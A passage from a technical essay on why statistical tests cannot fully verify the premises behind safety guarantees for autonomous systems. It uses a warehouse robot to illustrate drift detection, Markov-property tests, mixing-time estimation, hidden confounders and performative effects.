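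If the rate stays at 1.2%, the missed drift does no harm, because 1.2% is inside the interval. If the rate rises by the same amount again, to 1.6%, it is above the interval. A delivery with ten passages through the junction then has a 15% chance of at least one collision, while the certificate's worst case is 12%. Even the wider interval from the full model, with a permitted error of one in a million, extends only to about 1.6%.

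The test's chance of detecting a drift depends on the drift's size and timing. It would miss a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% halfway through the record only about 0.1% of the time. But suppose the rate is 0.9% for the first 8,000 visits and 1.4% for the last 2,000. The two halves differ by only 0.2 points on average, so the test misses the change 83% of the time, even though the current rate is above the interval. A test that searches for the best dividing point would do better here, but it needs a stricter threshold because it makes many comparisons.

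The operators can miss drift less often if they accept more false alarms. At a 20% significance level, the test would miss the original drift only 23% of the time, but it would raise a false alarm in one out of five records with no drift. They could also report an interval for the size of the change. If each half contained exactly 50 collisions, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 0.39 points to a rise of 0.39 points. A record with no visible drift is thus compatible with a rise almost as large as the one in the example, which readers could not tell from a report of "not rejected" alone.

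### Memory in a continuous state

The consistent tests of Markov order in the previous section apply to processes with finitely many possible values. A robot's position, speed and battery charge vary continuously, which makes the Markov property much harder to test.

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. The Markov property has this form, with the previous state as X, the next state as Y, and the current state and action as Z. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) prove a limit on tests of conditional independence when Z is continuous. If a test rejects with probability at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, then it also rejects with probability at most 5% for every other distribution, at any sample size. Such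 a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

The proof encodes X in the distant digits of Z. Suppose the robot is at 4.217 meters along an aisle, was at 7.35 meters one step ago, and has a memory, so its next position depends on both. Suppose a second robot's current position is 4.217000735 meters, with the previous position encoded in the last digits. Its exact current position reveals the previous one, so history adds nothing, and the second robot has the Markov property. Yet the positions in the two robots' logs differ by less than a thousandth of a millimeter. A test that rejected the first robot's log more than 5% of the time would also reject the second's more than 5% of the time, which exceeds its permitted rate of false rejections.

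A test could be designed to react to the distant digits, so Shah and Peters consider many ways to hide X and show that at least one works against any given test. They also show that some conditionally dependent distributions are well separated from every conditionally independent one, in the sense that for each conditionally independent distribution, some event has a probability that differs by at least about 1/24. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to distributions with a close conditionally independent neighbor. The event that separates them depends on how the digits are hidden, and no single test can check for all such events.

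The theorem assumes independent samples of X, Y and Z, which the operators could get by taking one sample from each of many separate runs. In outline, the trick also works for a single long run, since each position can include a copy of the one before it.

The result also applies to the premise of stationary transitions because, as Shah and Peters note, it covers tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal. Suppose each transition is labeled by whether it comes from the first or second half of the record. A constant transition law means that, once the current state is known, the label gives no further information about the next state. If the state is continuous, a test that limits false rejections for every constant law has no useful power to detect any change in the law.

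#### Dividing the state into cells

The theorem applies only when Z is continuous. If Z takes finitely many values, the operators can test each value separately and combine the results. At the junction, they can compare robots that arrive from the loading bay with robots that arrive from the charging dock. With 5,000 visits by each route, a test at the 5% level would almost always distinguish a 1.5% collision rate from a 0.5% rate.

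The number of comparisons soon becomes too large for the data. With 50 states and 4 actions, there are 200 combinations of state and action, or 10,000 if the operators also include the previous state. A million transitions, spread evenly, would provide 100 for each of the 10,000 combinations. At a 1% collision rate, each combination would have about one collision, which is far too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. If the operators include one more earlier state, they have two transitions for each combination.

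Dividing a continuous state into cells also changes the hypothesis being tested. A robot's motion can be Markov in its exact position but not when the log records only its cell, because the previous cell helps indicate where in the current cell the robot is. If the verifier uses the cell model, however, the relevant hypothesis is that the sequence of cells is Markov.

#### What smoothness buys

The hidden-digit robot behaves very differently at two positions less than a thousandth of a millimeter apart. If engineers can rule out such behavior, useful tests become possible. Shah and Peters propose one for single numerical variables X and Y, which they call the generalized covariance measure:

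1. Predict X from Z, and separately predict Y from Z, with any suitable regression method.
2. For each observation, multiply the error in the first prediction by the error in the second.
3. Add up these products and divide by an estimate of the sum's standard deviation.

If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and the regressions are good enough, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The main requirement is that the product of the two mean squared prediction errors, measured against the best possible predictions from Z, shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 observations and variables scaled to a variance of 1, the product must be well below 1/10,000, so if the two errors are equal, each must be well below 0.01. When Z is a single number, regressions can meet this requirement if the best prediction of each variable changes at a limited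 rate as Z changes.

The requirement gets stricter as the state gains coordinates. At least one of the two prediction functions must have a smoothness β that satisfies β/(2β + d) ≥ 1/4, or equivalently β ≥ d/2, where d is the number of coordinates in Z and β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives the function has. A state with ten continuous coordinates therefore needs a smoothness of at least 5.

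Smoothness also does not let the test detect every kind of memory. The test detects an average covariance between X and Y given Z. If a fast approach pushes the robot's next position to the left in half the warehouse and to the right in the other half, the effects can cancel, and the test would miss them however long the record is.

Physics may well justify assuming smoothness, but the data cannot, because they do not distinguish the smooth robot from the one with hidden digits. Shah and Peters note, however, that conditional independence is testable if the distribution of X given Z is known. The operators could meet this condition for a suspected cause, such as approach speed, by choosing the speed at random with known probabilities. They could then test, without assuming smoothness, whether speed affects the next state, though the test would not cover causes they did not randomize.

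### How long a record the mixing time needs

The mixing time is usually defined as the number of steps, from the worst starting state, until the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

Suppose a leak sometimes wets the floor at the junction. Dry spells last 10,000 visits on average and wet spells about 1,100, so the floor is wet on a tenth of visits. If it is wet now, the probability that it is wet takes about 1,280 visits to fall to 35%, which is within 25 percentage points of the long-run 10%. Yet about a third of records of 10,000 visits contain no wet visit. Even with a moisture sensor, the operators could not estimate from those records how long wet spells last.

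Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample*, turn this kind of difficulty into general lower bounds. Their results concern reversible chains, which in the long run move from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A. They estimate the spectral gap, a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the starting state's influence fades at each step. Its reciprocal, the relaxation time, limits the mixing time from both sides:

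(1/γ − 1) × ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) × ln(4/π)

Here π is the long-run frequency of the rarest state. For the two-aisle robot with a switching probability of 0.01, γ is 0.02 and π is 0.5, so the mixing time is between 34 and 104 steps. Its exact value is 35.

The first lower bound concerns rare states. For any estimator and any record of at most 1/(4π) steps, there is a two-state chain in which every state has long-run probability at least π, but the estimate of the gap γ is wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. The second concerns large numbers of states. To estimate γ within a constant factor, a method may need a record whose length is proportional to d ln(d)/γ, where d is the number of states. With 50 states and a gap of 0.01, this is about 19,600 steps times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

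Hsu and colleagues also give the first procedure that computes an interval for the mixing time from a single run, at a chosen confidence level and with no prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The procedure estimates the transition probabilities out of each state, then calculates how far errors in those estimates could shift γ. Because of the Markov property, the accuracy of the estimates for each state depends only on the number of visits to that state. Estimating γ directly fails because the error depends on γ and π, which are unknown. The width of the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the record.

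This interval needs the Markov property and stationary transitions, so operators who use it to check mixing must already have support for those premises. It also needs reversibility, which a warehouse with one-way aisles would violate. Hsu and colleagues warn that, without reversibility, a direct approach could give an interval that shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d)). With d = 50 states, halving its width would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. Wolfer and Alquier (2026) report in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* that later methods largely avoid this penalty.

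An extended paper with the same title, by Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), improves the estimator by skipping steps. Successive states in a slow chain hardly differ, so the estimator uses every second step, then every fourth, and so on, until the thinned chain's gap is large enough to estimate well. This reduces the sufficient record length from about 1/(πγ³) to about 1/(πγ), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50 equally common states and a gap of 0.01, these expressions equal 50 million and 5,000. If all states are equally common, the improved length matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

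#### Averaging over the starting state

Wolfer and Alquier average over starting states, weighting each by its long-run frequency, instead of using the worst one. The average-mixing time at threshold ξ is the number of steps it takes for the average distance from the long-run probabilities to fall to ξ or below. It equals the time at which the β-mixing coefficient of the stationary chain falls to ξ.

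They prove that a record of about t × d²/ξ² steps, multiplied by logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the average-mixing time, where t is the ordinary mixing time and d is the number of states. The estimate falls between the average-mixing times at thresholds 3ξ/2 and ξ/2. With a mixing time of 50 steps, 50 states and ξ = 1/4, the formula gives 2 million steps before the logarithmic factors. Unlike the record needed to estimate the ordinary mixing time, this one does not have to be longer when some states are very rare.

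Averaging over starting states can hide slow mixing from a rare state, as the wet floor example shows. At a threshold of 1/4, the floor's average-mixing time is as short as the definition allows, because the floor is usually dry and a dry start is already close to the long-run probabilities. At a threshold of 0.01, it is about 2,890 visits. Wolfer and Alquier show that the average-mixing time can still support bounds on long-run averages, given a known form for the rate of mixing. It is harder to use for a guarantee that must hold from every starting state, because the rare state may be the dangerous one.

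#### The delayed register

In October 2026, Judd and Esposito published nearly matching lower bounds in *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*. The "impossibility" is that, below a certain record length, no estimator can keep its probability of failure under a chosen level δ for every chain in the class. Wolfer and Alquier's estimator can do this with a long enough record.

The main construction is a chain that Judd and Esposito call a delayed register. Its state is a row of k binary digits. At each step, the chain removes the oldest digit and adds a new one at the other end. The new digit equals the removed one with probability (1 + a)/2, where a is small, so the new digit is almost a fair coin flip.

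Before k steps, some of the original digits are still in the row, so the chain is clearly not mixed. After k steps, the chain has replaced every digit. Each new digit depends only slightly on an old one, but these small dependences add up across the row. The total grows roughly in proportion to a√k, so if two chains differ slightly in a, the mixing coefficient after k steps can be just below the threshold for one, which has mixed, and just above it for the other, which has not.

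To tell the two chains apart, an estimator has to measure a, and each step provides only one coin flip. The values of a for the two chains differ by at most a constant multiple of ξε/√k, where ε is the permitted relative error in the mixing coefficient. The number of flips needed to distinguish two coins with slightly different biases is proportional to the inverse square of the difference. The necessary record length is therefore proportional to k/(ξε)², and k is close to the mixing time.

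For a row of 100 digits, with ξ and ε both 1/4, one chain repeats the old digit about 52.4% of the time and the other about 54.9%. Distinguishing them with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 4,300 steps, or 43 times the first chain's mixing time.

The theorem's own bound is much weaker. It divides by 48πe³⁴, about 9 × 10¹⁶, so in this example it requires fewer than one step. Judd and Esposito's second construction has a constant of 1,320 instead, at a fixed threshold of 1/20. For a mixing time of 1,000 steps, a relative error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, it gives a minimum of about 122 steps, shorter than the mixing time itself. A variant of this construction shows that the necessary length also grows with roughly the square of the number of states, apart from a logarithmic factor, but it applies only when ε is below about one in a million.

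Under these theorems, the necessary length doubles when the mixing time doubles and quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The theorems give only this scaling, so the operators cannot determine from them whether 10,000 visits are enough.

Hsu and colleagues note that the problem is much easier for someone who can restart the chain in any chosen state. The operators could do this with a robot in a test hall by placing it in a rare state as often as they like, but not with conditions beyond their control.

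### What dependence does to the interval

If the recorded state has the Markov property, collisions at the junction are independent draws and the interval is valid, even if the robot mixes slowly. If the log doesn't record whether the floor is wet, the draws are no longer independent, because visits during the same wet or dry spell share a hidden cause.

Judd and Esposito describe the effect of dependence on averages as a conservative reduction in the effective sample size. Suppose 50 visits carry as much information as one independent visit. The 10,000 visits with 100 collisions are then equivalent to 200 independent visits with 2 collisions. The estimated rate is still 1%, but the upper end of the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval rises from about 1.3% to about 4.6%. This conversion is exact only if visits come in blocks of 50 with identical outcomes, and is otherwise a rule of thumb.

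If the ten passages in a delivery may not be independent, the operators can also add their collision probabilities, which gives an upper bound of about 46% on the probability of a collision during the delivery, instead of 12%.

Even weak dependence between successive visits can produce a factor of 50. Suppose the robot collides on 6% of visits when the floor is wet and on about 0.44% when it is dry, which averages 1%. The correlation between successive visits is only about 0.03, but it fades so slowly that the variance of the observed collision rate over 10,000 visits is about 51 times what it would be if visits were independent.

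The operators could widen the interval if they knew this factor. But a third of records contain no wet visit. In those records the collisions are independent, at a rate of 0.44%, so a 5% test of independence rejects at most 5% of the time. Such a record contains about 44 collisions, and the upper end of its 99% interval is about 0.64%, but the robot will collide on 6% of its visits when the leak returns.

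## Premises about conditions the data do not contain

With 32,000 visits instead of 10,000, the robot's operators would very probably detect the drift their first test had only an even chance of catching. More data of the same kind would not help test some other premises, because the record would look the same whether those premises were true or false. Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper by the economist Koopmans. Koopmans separated problems of statistical inference, which come from having a finite sample, from problems of identification, which would remain even if researchers knew the exact probability distribution of their observations.

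Opinion polls lack data on the people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that election polls in the United States now often have response rates below 2%. At such rates, if pollsters assume nothing about the people who don't respond, the true support for a candidate could lie anywhere in a range at least 98 percentage points wide. Calling ten times as many people doesn't narrow the range. According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the only remedies are stronger assumptions or a new way of sampling that produces a different kind of data.

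*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), a statistics paper on counting people who appear on none of the available lists, states that data can test an assumption that restricts the distribution of the observed data, but not one that concerns only how to extrapolate from those data to the missing data. Every guarantee for a deployed system needs some assumptions about extrapolation.

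### The future

Suppose the collision rate at the junction is always 1% in one warehouse, but in another it rises from 1% to 3% when the recording stops. Every possible log has the same probability in both warehouses, so any test of whether the rate is constant rejects that hypothesis equally often in both. If the test rejects at most 5% of the time when the rate is constant, it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting in the second warehouse, however long the log is.

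David Hume raised the general problem in 1739. According to Henderson's reconstruction in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume argued that inferences from past to future presuppose that nature is uniform, and that nothing can establish this. Logic alone cannot rule out a change in nature, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change", and any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

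If the collision rate has stayed the same in each of the last twelve months, the operators can use that record to limit the chance of a change next month, but only by again assuming that the future resembles the past. If each month has the same independent chance of a change, twelve months without one put a 95% upper limit of 22% on that chance. Applying this limit to next month assumes that its chance of a change is the same as in the last twelve.

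None of this is a reason to expect a rate of 3%. Manski discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which we cannot tell from the data alone whether objects that have always been green will stay green or turn blue. He answers that a scientist who understands color in terms of the electromagnetic spectrum and assumes that the physical properties of objects are stable can reasonably find only the first prediction credible. The operators have similar grounds for expecting rubber to grip dry concrete next month as it does now, but much weaker grounds for expecting the warehouse staff to keep the same habits.

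Where such grounds are weak, Manski recommends reporting a range under an assumption people can believe. With no assumption, next month's collision rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the operators assume that the rate will move by at most half a percentage point, the interval widens from 0.76%–1.29% to 0.26%–1.79%, and the worst case for a delivery with ten passages rises from 12% to about 17%. They have to base the half point on knowledge of the warehouse, since the log is compatible with any figure.

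The premise can be tested for next month once that month's log is available, which is one reason to monitor a deployed system for change. But by then the guarantee will be about the following month, for which there is no data yet.

### Regimes that have not started yet

A new regime is a lasting change in conditions that alters the transition law, such as a leak that wets the floor. If such a change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at each step, the chance that a record of 10,000 steps contains no part of the new regime is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

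By the rule of three, a car that has driven a million miles without a failure has a 95% upper bound of three failures per million miles. If an event has probability p at each of n independent steps, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For 10,000 steps, the limit is 3 in 10,000.

That assurance is weak, because at a rate of 3 in 10,000 the new regime would have a 95% chance of starting within the next 10,000 steps. To bring that probability below 1%, the operators would need about 3 million steps without a new regime, or 300 times as many as the guarantee covers. By the same arithmetic, road testing requires a great many miles. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe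 operation*, cite a calculation that an autonomous vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The operators should ask the same about their own records, because a log that records only collisions might not reveal a regime that had started but not yet caused one.

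The rule bounds how often a regime starts, but not how long it lasts or how dangerous it is. If the new regime takes up 10% of future visits and the old rate of 1% applies to the rest, the overall collision rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. As in the poll, the width of the range equals the share of unobserved cases, but here the operators don't know that share.

The rule also assumes a constant rate. Suppose the regime is a brake fault whose probability per step grows in proportion to the robot's age, and a new robot again has a 37% chance of avoiding it for its first 10,000 steps. If the robot does avoid it, the chance that the fault appears in the next 10,000 steps is 95%, compared with 63% at a constant rate. Or suppose the log runs from January to October, and the regime starts when temporary staff arrive each November. The chance of it starting was zero throughout the record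 and is close to one in the following month.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that the usual failure-rate models for autonomous vehicles assume a constant rate and independent events, and that software updates or changing surroundings can violate both assumptions. They still consider the models a useful approximation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes a constant rate until a major change, such as a move to another country, and a second rate afterward. A joint probability distribution links the two rates. Until the vehicle has driven in the new country, only this distribution connects the earlier driving record to the new rate, and that record cannot be used to test the distribution.

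The operators can create a regime if they can name it. For example, they could wet the floor of a test hall and count collisions there. Vehicle developers do something similar when they stage dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for them. But Zhao and colleagues point out that covering many scenarios is not enough to estimate overall risk, which also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in operation. If the scenarios are simulated, the estimate also depends on how closely the simulation resembles the road. The operators still cannot stage regimes that nobody has thought of.

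### Hidden causes of both actions and outcomes

The missing conditions discussed so far lie outside the period the record covers. A record can also mislead about the period it does cover, if it omits something that influenced both the actions and their results.

Suppose staff steered the robot by remote control during the recording and chose a fast or slow approach to the junction. They could see whether the floor was wet, but the log does not include this.

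| Floor | Share of visits | How often staff chose the fast approach | Collision rate of the fast approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wet | 10% | 1% | 20% |

Nearly all the fast approaches in the log took place on a dry floor. Their recorded collision rate is

(0.9 × 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.54%.

The robot that replaces the staff cannot see the water. If it always approaches fast, its collision rate is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.45%, more than four times the 0.54% estimated from the log. A longer log would only narrow the confidence interval around that estimate.

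Jing and Nakahira (2025) give the general formulas in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*. The recorded transition law weights each hidden condition by how common it is and how often people took the action under it, while the law in deployment weights it only by how common it is. The two laws agree if people ignored the hidden condition when choosing actions, or if it had no effect on the outcome. In their example, an action looks safe with probability 1 in the record but is safe with probability 0.55 in deployment, because people never took it under the hidden condition that makes it dangerous.

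Tests of the other premises don't reveal this. Jing and Nakahira assume that, given the recorded state, the hidden condition is independent of everything that happened earlier, so the recorded state has the Markov property. If the staff's habits also don't change, the recorded transition law is constant. A perfect test of either premise would then correctly accept it, even though the guarantee would still be wrong.

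Jing and Nakahira also simulated a car on a road of varying slipperiness. The drivers in the record saw how slippery the road was and braked harder when it was slicker, but the record left slipperiness out. The target was an 80% probability of obeying a varying speed limit over ten steps. Jing and Nakahira compared two controllers, each with a safety certificate, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function whose properties prove that a given system can stay within its safe states. The first controller used the recorded statistics and missed the target, even though every action it took satisfied its certificate. The second corrected for the hidden cause and met the target. However, Jing and Nakahira gave it an unbiased estimate of long-term safety instead of having it learn one from the record, so the simulation shows that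 a correct estimate is useful but not how hard it is to obtain.

#### What the record still implies

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in a simple one-step choice with a hidden cause, the record sets bounds on the average result of an action but does not determine it. Staff chose the fast approach on 45.1% of visits, and 0.245% of all visits were fast approaches that ended in a collision. The result of a fast approach on the other 54.9% of visits is unknown. If it would never have caused a collision on those visits, the collision rate with a fast approach on every visit is 0.245%, and if it always would have, the rate is about 55.1%. The true rate of 2.45% lies in this range, which is far too wide for a safety guarantee. If engineers know from physics that a fast approach collides at most 20% of the time on any floor, the upper bound falls to about 11%.

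#### Randomized actions and added sensors

The direct remedy is to randomize the action. If a coin toss decides each approach, the floor cannot influence the choice, and the recorded collision rate of the fast approach converges to the correct 2.45%. But 5,000 fast approaches would cause about 120 collisions, whereas the staff's choices caused about 25 in 10,000 visits. The measured rate is also an average over the floor conditions during the experiment, so if the leak worsens and the floor is wet on 20% of visits, the rate rises to 4.4%.

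A moisture sensor is safer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the backdoor criterion, a condition under which recorded variables are enough to correct for hidden causes. If wetness is the only hidden cause, the operators can estimate the collision rate separately for wet and dry floors, then average the two rates, weighted by how common each condition is. They would still have little data on the case that matters most, fast approaches on a wet floor, which the staff made about ten times in 10,000 visits. If two of those ten ended in collisions, the 99% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 65%.

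Sensor data alone cannot establish that wetness is the only hidden cause. Jing and Nakahira describe another method, which measures a mediator instead of the hidden cause. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which the action has its whole effect. The robot's speed at the junction could be the mediator, on the assumption that the command to approach fast affects collisions only through speed. The method also depends on the assumption that the hidden cause does not directly influence the mediator, but a wet floor may well change the speed the robot reaches.

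An assessor cannot always make up for missing detail by being cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when to override a car's planned maneuver. Such software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if logs count failures without distinguishing the two types, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs conservatively.

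### The system's effect on its surroundings

The robot's arrival may change how people in the warehouse behave. If they learn that it always stops for them, they may start to walk in front of it, much as Dalrymple and colleagues imagined drivers becoming more aggressive around autonomous cars.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a model of this effect, in which the transition law depends on the policy in use. Data recorded under the staff's policy are evidence about the law under that policy, but the guarantee depends on the law under the robot's policy. Two warehouses could respond identically to the staff and differently to the robot, so this is also an identification problem. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn policies from rewards, ignores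 the effect. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that even research on changing environments typically assumes that the changes are limited in size and independent of the policy.

A trial deployment produces the missing kind of data because people respond to the actual robot, but they may respond slowly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment whose behavior depends on its own previous behavior as well as on the policy. Suppose the collision rate starts at 1% and rises toward 2%, closing 1% of the remaining gap each day. A 30-day trial with 10,000 visits would show an average rate of about 1.14%, with a 99% interval that extends to about 1.44%. The true rate would pass that limit about four weeks after the trial ended. A test at the 5% significance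 level that compares the two halves of the trial would detect the rise only about 9% of the time.

A trial could also be too small to show how people would treat a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues propose starting with a few vehicles and adding more as evidence of safe operation builds up. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation during which the risk of an accident stays within a chosen limit. A growing fleet gets through that amount faster, so the horizon in months grows more slowly than it would for a fleet of constant size. Their basic model assumes that every demand on the system, such as a trip or a mile, has the same independent probability of an accident. This assumption fits poorly if people treat a thousand robots differently from ten, because the expansion the calculation permits would then change that probability.

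The operators could also retrain the model after each deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that a version of this process converges to a stable policy if the transition law and the rewards respond smoothly to how often the system visits each state and takes each action there. A policy is stable if retraining on the data it generates would not change it. The proof assumes smoothness, but data from a handful of policies cannot rule out a sudden jump in the transition law or the rewards between those policies, for example if staff tolerate robots up to a certain number and then begin to obstruct them.

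A deployed system can also prevent the evidence needed to judge it from being collected. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, the record does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors must then reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and that the answer depends on the model they use, including how it represents other road users' reactions.

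A company with many warehouses could separate the robots' influence from other changes by choosing at random which warehouses receive robots first and comparing the two groups. This would test whether the robots change behavior that affects collisions, such as how often people step into the aisles, at the trial's scale and over its duration. It would not cover slower adaptation, a larger fleet, or the response to the next version of the policy.

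## How tests of the premises perform in simulations

A test can give the wrong answer about a premise even when the record contains the relevant conditions. Simulations can measure how often this happens, because the programmer decides whether the premise is true, generates many records and counts the rejections. If the premise is true, the share of rejections should match the test's level. If it is false, the share estimates the test's power, but only against the violation the programmer chose.

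These figures are more accurate when more records are simulated. If a test's true rejection rate is 5%, the rate measured in 500 records will fall between about 3% and 7% with 95% probability. With 100 records, the range is about 1% to 9%.

### The forward-backward test

Chen and Hong's 2012 test of the Markov property for time series estimates the distribution of each measurement, given earlier ones, by fitting polynomials to nearby data points (Shi, Wan and colleagues, *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, 2020). This works badly when the state has many coordinates, because hardly any points are then close together. The test also relies on a single prediction, and errors in it can bias the result, as Shi points out in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of such tests.

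Shi and colleagues use two predictions, one forward in time and one backward. Suppose robots circulate on a loop, half of them moving 0.1 meters per step and the other half 0.5, and the log records only position. For a robot at 4.2 meters, the best prediction of its next position is the average, 4.5, and the best prediction of its previous position is 3.9. A fast robot goes on to 4.7 and came from 3.7, so the errors are +0.2 and −0.2. A slow robot goes on to 4.3 and came from 4.1, so the errors are −0.2 and +0.2. The product of the two errors is −0.04 in both cases, which shows that the current position leaves out history that would help predict the next one. If each robot instead drew a new speed at random at every step, the product would be +0.04 as often as −0.04 and average zero.

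The full test has five steps:

1. Choose 100 random pairs of wave-shaped functions. One function in each pair applies to the next state, the other to an earlier state and action. The averages of all such functions determine a whole distribution, so the test can also detect memory that affects only the spread of the next position, for example.
2. Divide the trajectories into three groups. For each group, use the other two to train a forward learner, which predicts the first function from the current state and action, and a backward learner, which predicts the second function from the state and action that came next. Shi and colleagues use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.
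3. In the group left out of the training, multiply the forward errors by the backward errors and average the products. Repeat this with the two predictions up to eight steps further apart, because an influence may skip some steps.
4. Scale each average by the square root of the number of products and take the largest absolute value. The functions are complex-valued, so each average has a real and an imaginary part, and the maximum is over 100 × 9 × 2 = 1,800 numbers.
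5. Simulate normally distributed numbers with the same estimated variances and correlations, and record the largest each time. The threshold for a test at the 5% level is the value that this maximum exceeds in 5% of the simulations.

If the Markov property holds, the average product tends to zero when either learner is exactly right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so two errors of 0.05 bias the average by at most about 0.0025. The generalized covariance measure of Shah and Peters works on the same principle and requires similar accuracy.

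Like that measure, the test cannot detect every kind of memory. Shi notes that for some violations the average products are zero for every pair of functions and every gap.

### A simulated patient and a hidden tiger

Shi and colleagues first tried the test on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. In their model, blood glucose is a linear function of glucose, food, exercise and insulin over the previous four hours, plus random noise. The coefficients were estimated from real patients. They simulated 500 data sets each for groups of 10, 15 and 20 patients, with eight weeks of hourly readings (1,344) per patient. They tested histories of one to ten hours. In this model, only histories of four hours or more have the Markov property.

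The test rejected at close to the intended rates of 5% and 10% in almost all cases with histories of four hours or more. Its power to reject shorter histories rose with the number of patients.

Shi and colleagues choose a history length by starting at one hour and adding hours until the test no longer rejects. The test's level limits the risk of going past four hours by mistake, but the risk of stopping too early depends on its power. If the test detects a missing fourth hour in 80% of data sets, the procedure stops too early in at least 20% of them. Shi and colleagues used a 1% level, which makes an unnecessarily long history less likely but makes a history that is too short more likely, even though the second mistake is worse for a safety guarantee.

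They judged the procedure by the rewards of the policies it led to. In almost all cases, policies trained with the history length it chose earned at least about as much as those trained with any fixed length from one to ten hours. This is good evidence that the procedure helps produce an effective treatment policy, but weaker evidence for a guarantee, because a policy can earn high average rewards even if its model underestimates a rare harm.

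The other simulation, the Tiger problem, has a hidden state. In this standard puzzle from research on decisions under uncertainty, a tiger is behind one of two doors. An agent listens 20 times, and each sound points to the correct door with probability 0.7. The agent then opens a door at random. The sounds are not Markov for any fixed history length, because every earlier sound gives some information about where the tiger is.

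An earlier sound adds less information when the agent has already counted more sounds. When the agent has counted only the latest sound, and it pointed left, the next one will point left with probability 64% if the sound before the latest also pointed left, and 50% if it pointed right. When the agent has counted the last seven sounds, five pointing left and two pointing right, the probability is 69% if the sound before those seven pointed left, and 64% if it pointed right. Longer histories are therefore harder for a test to reject, even though they are still incomplete.

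Shi and colleagues generated data sets of 50, 100 or 200 trajectories. The test's power rose with the number of trajectories and fell with the length of the history. At the 10% level, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the data sets in almost all cases. Shi also reports that at the 5% level, power was very close to 1 with at least 100 trajectories and histories of up to seven steps. Adding the tiger's true position to the state, which restores the Markov property, lowered the rejection rate to about the intended level in almost all cases.

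Detecting the hidden state takes only about 2,000 sounds, but the tiger is an easy case. It stays behind the same door for a whole trajectory, affects every sound and is behind each door in about half of the trajectories. The leak in the warehouse is harder to detect because many of the robot's records contain no wet visit.

#### Generating the predictions

A 2023 variant by Zhou and colleagues, described in Shi's survey, replaces the random forests with neural networks that generate random samples. A forward generator draws possible next states for a given state and action, and a backward generator draws possible earlier states and actions. The test uses averages over many draws in place of the forests' predictions, then multiplies the errors as before.

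According to Shi, the simulations by Zhou and colleagues also showed that the 2020 test sometimes rejects a true premise too often, and he considers the newer test's p-values more reliable. A test that rejects too readily will also reject many false premises, so power in a simulation is hard to interpret without the false rejection rate under similar conditions. For the Tiger problem, that rate comes from the runs that include the tiger's position in the state.

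### A test for changes in value

The usual way to look for a change over time is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test. To run one, the robot's operators subtract the average speed over the whole record from each reading and add up the differences in order. If the mean speed is constant, the sum wanders around zero. If the mean rises halfway through, the sum falls steadily and then climbs back to zero. The test in effect compares the averages before and after every possible change point, so the operators don't have to guess where the change is.

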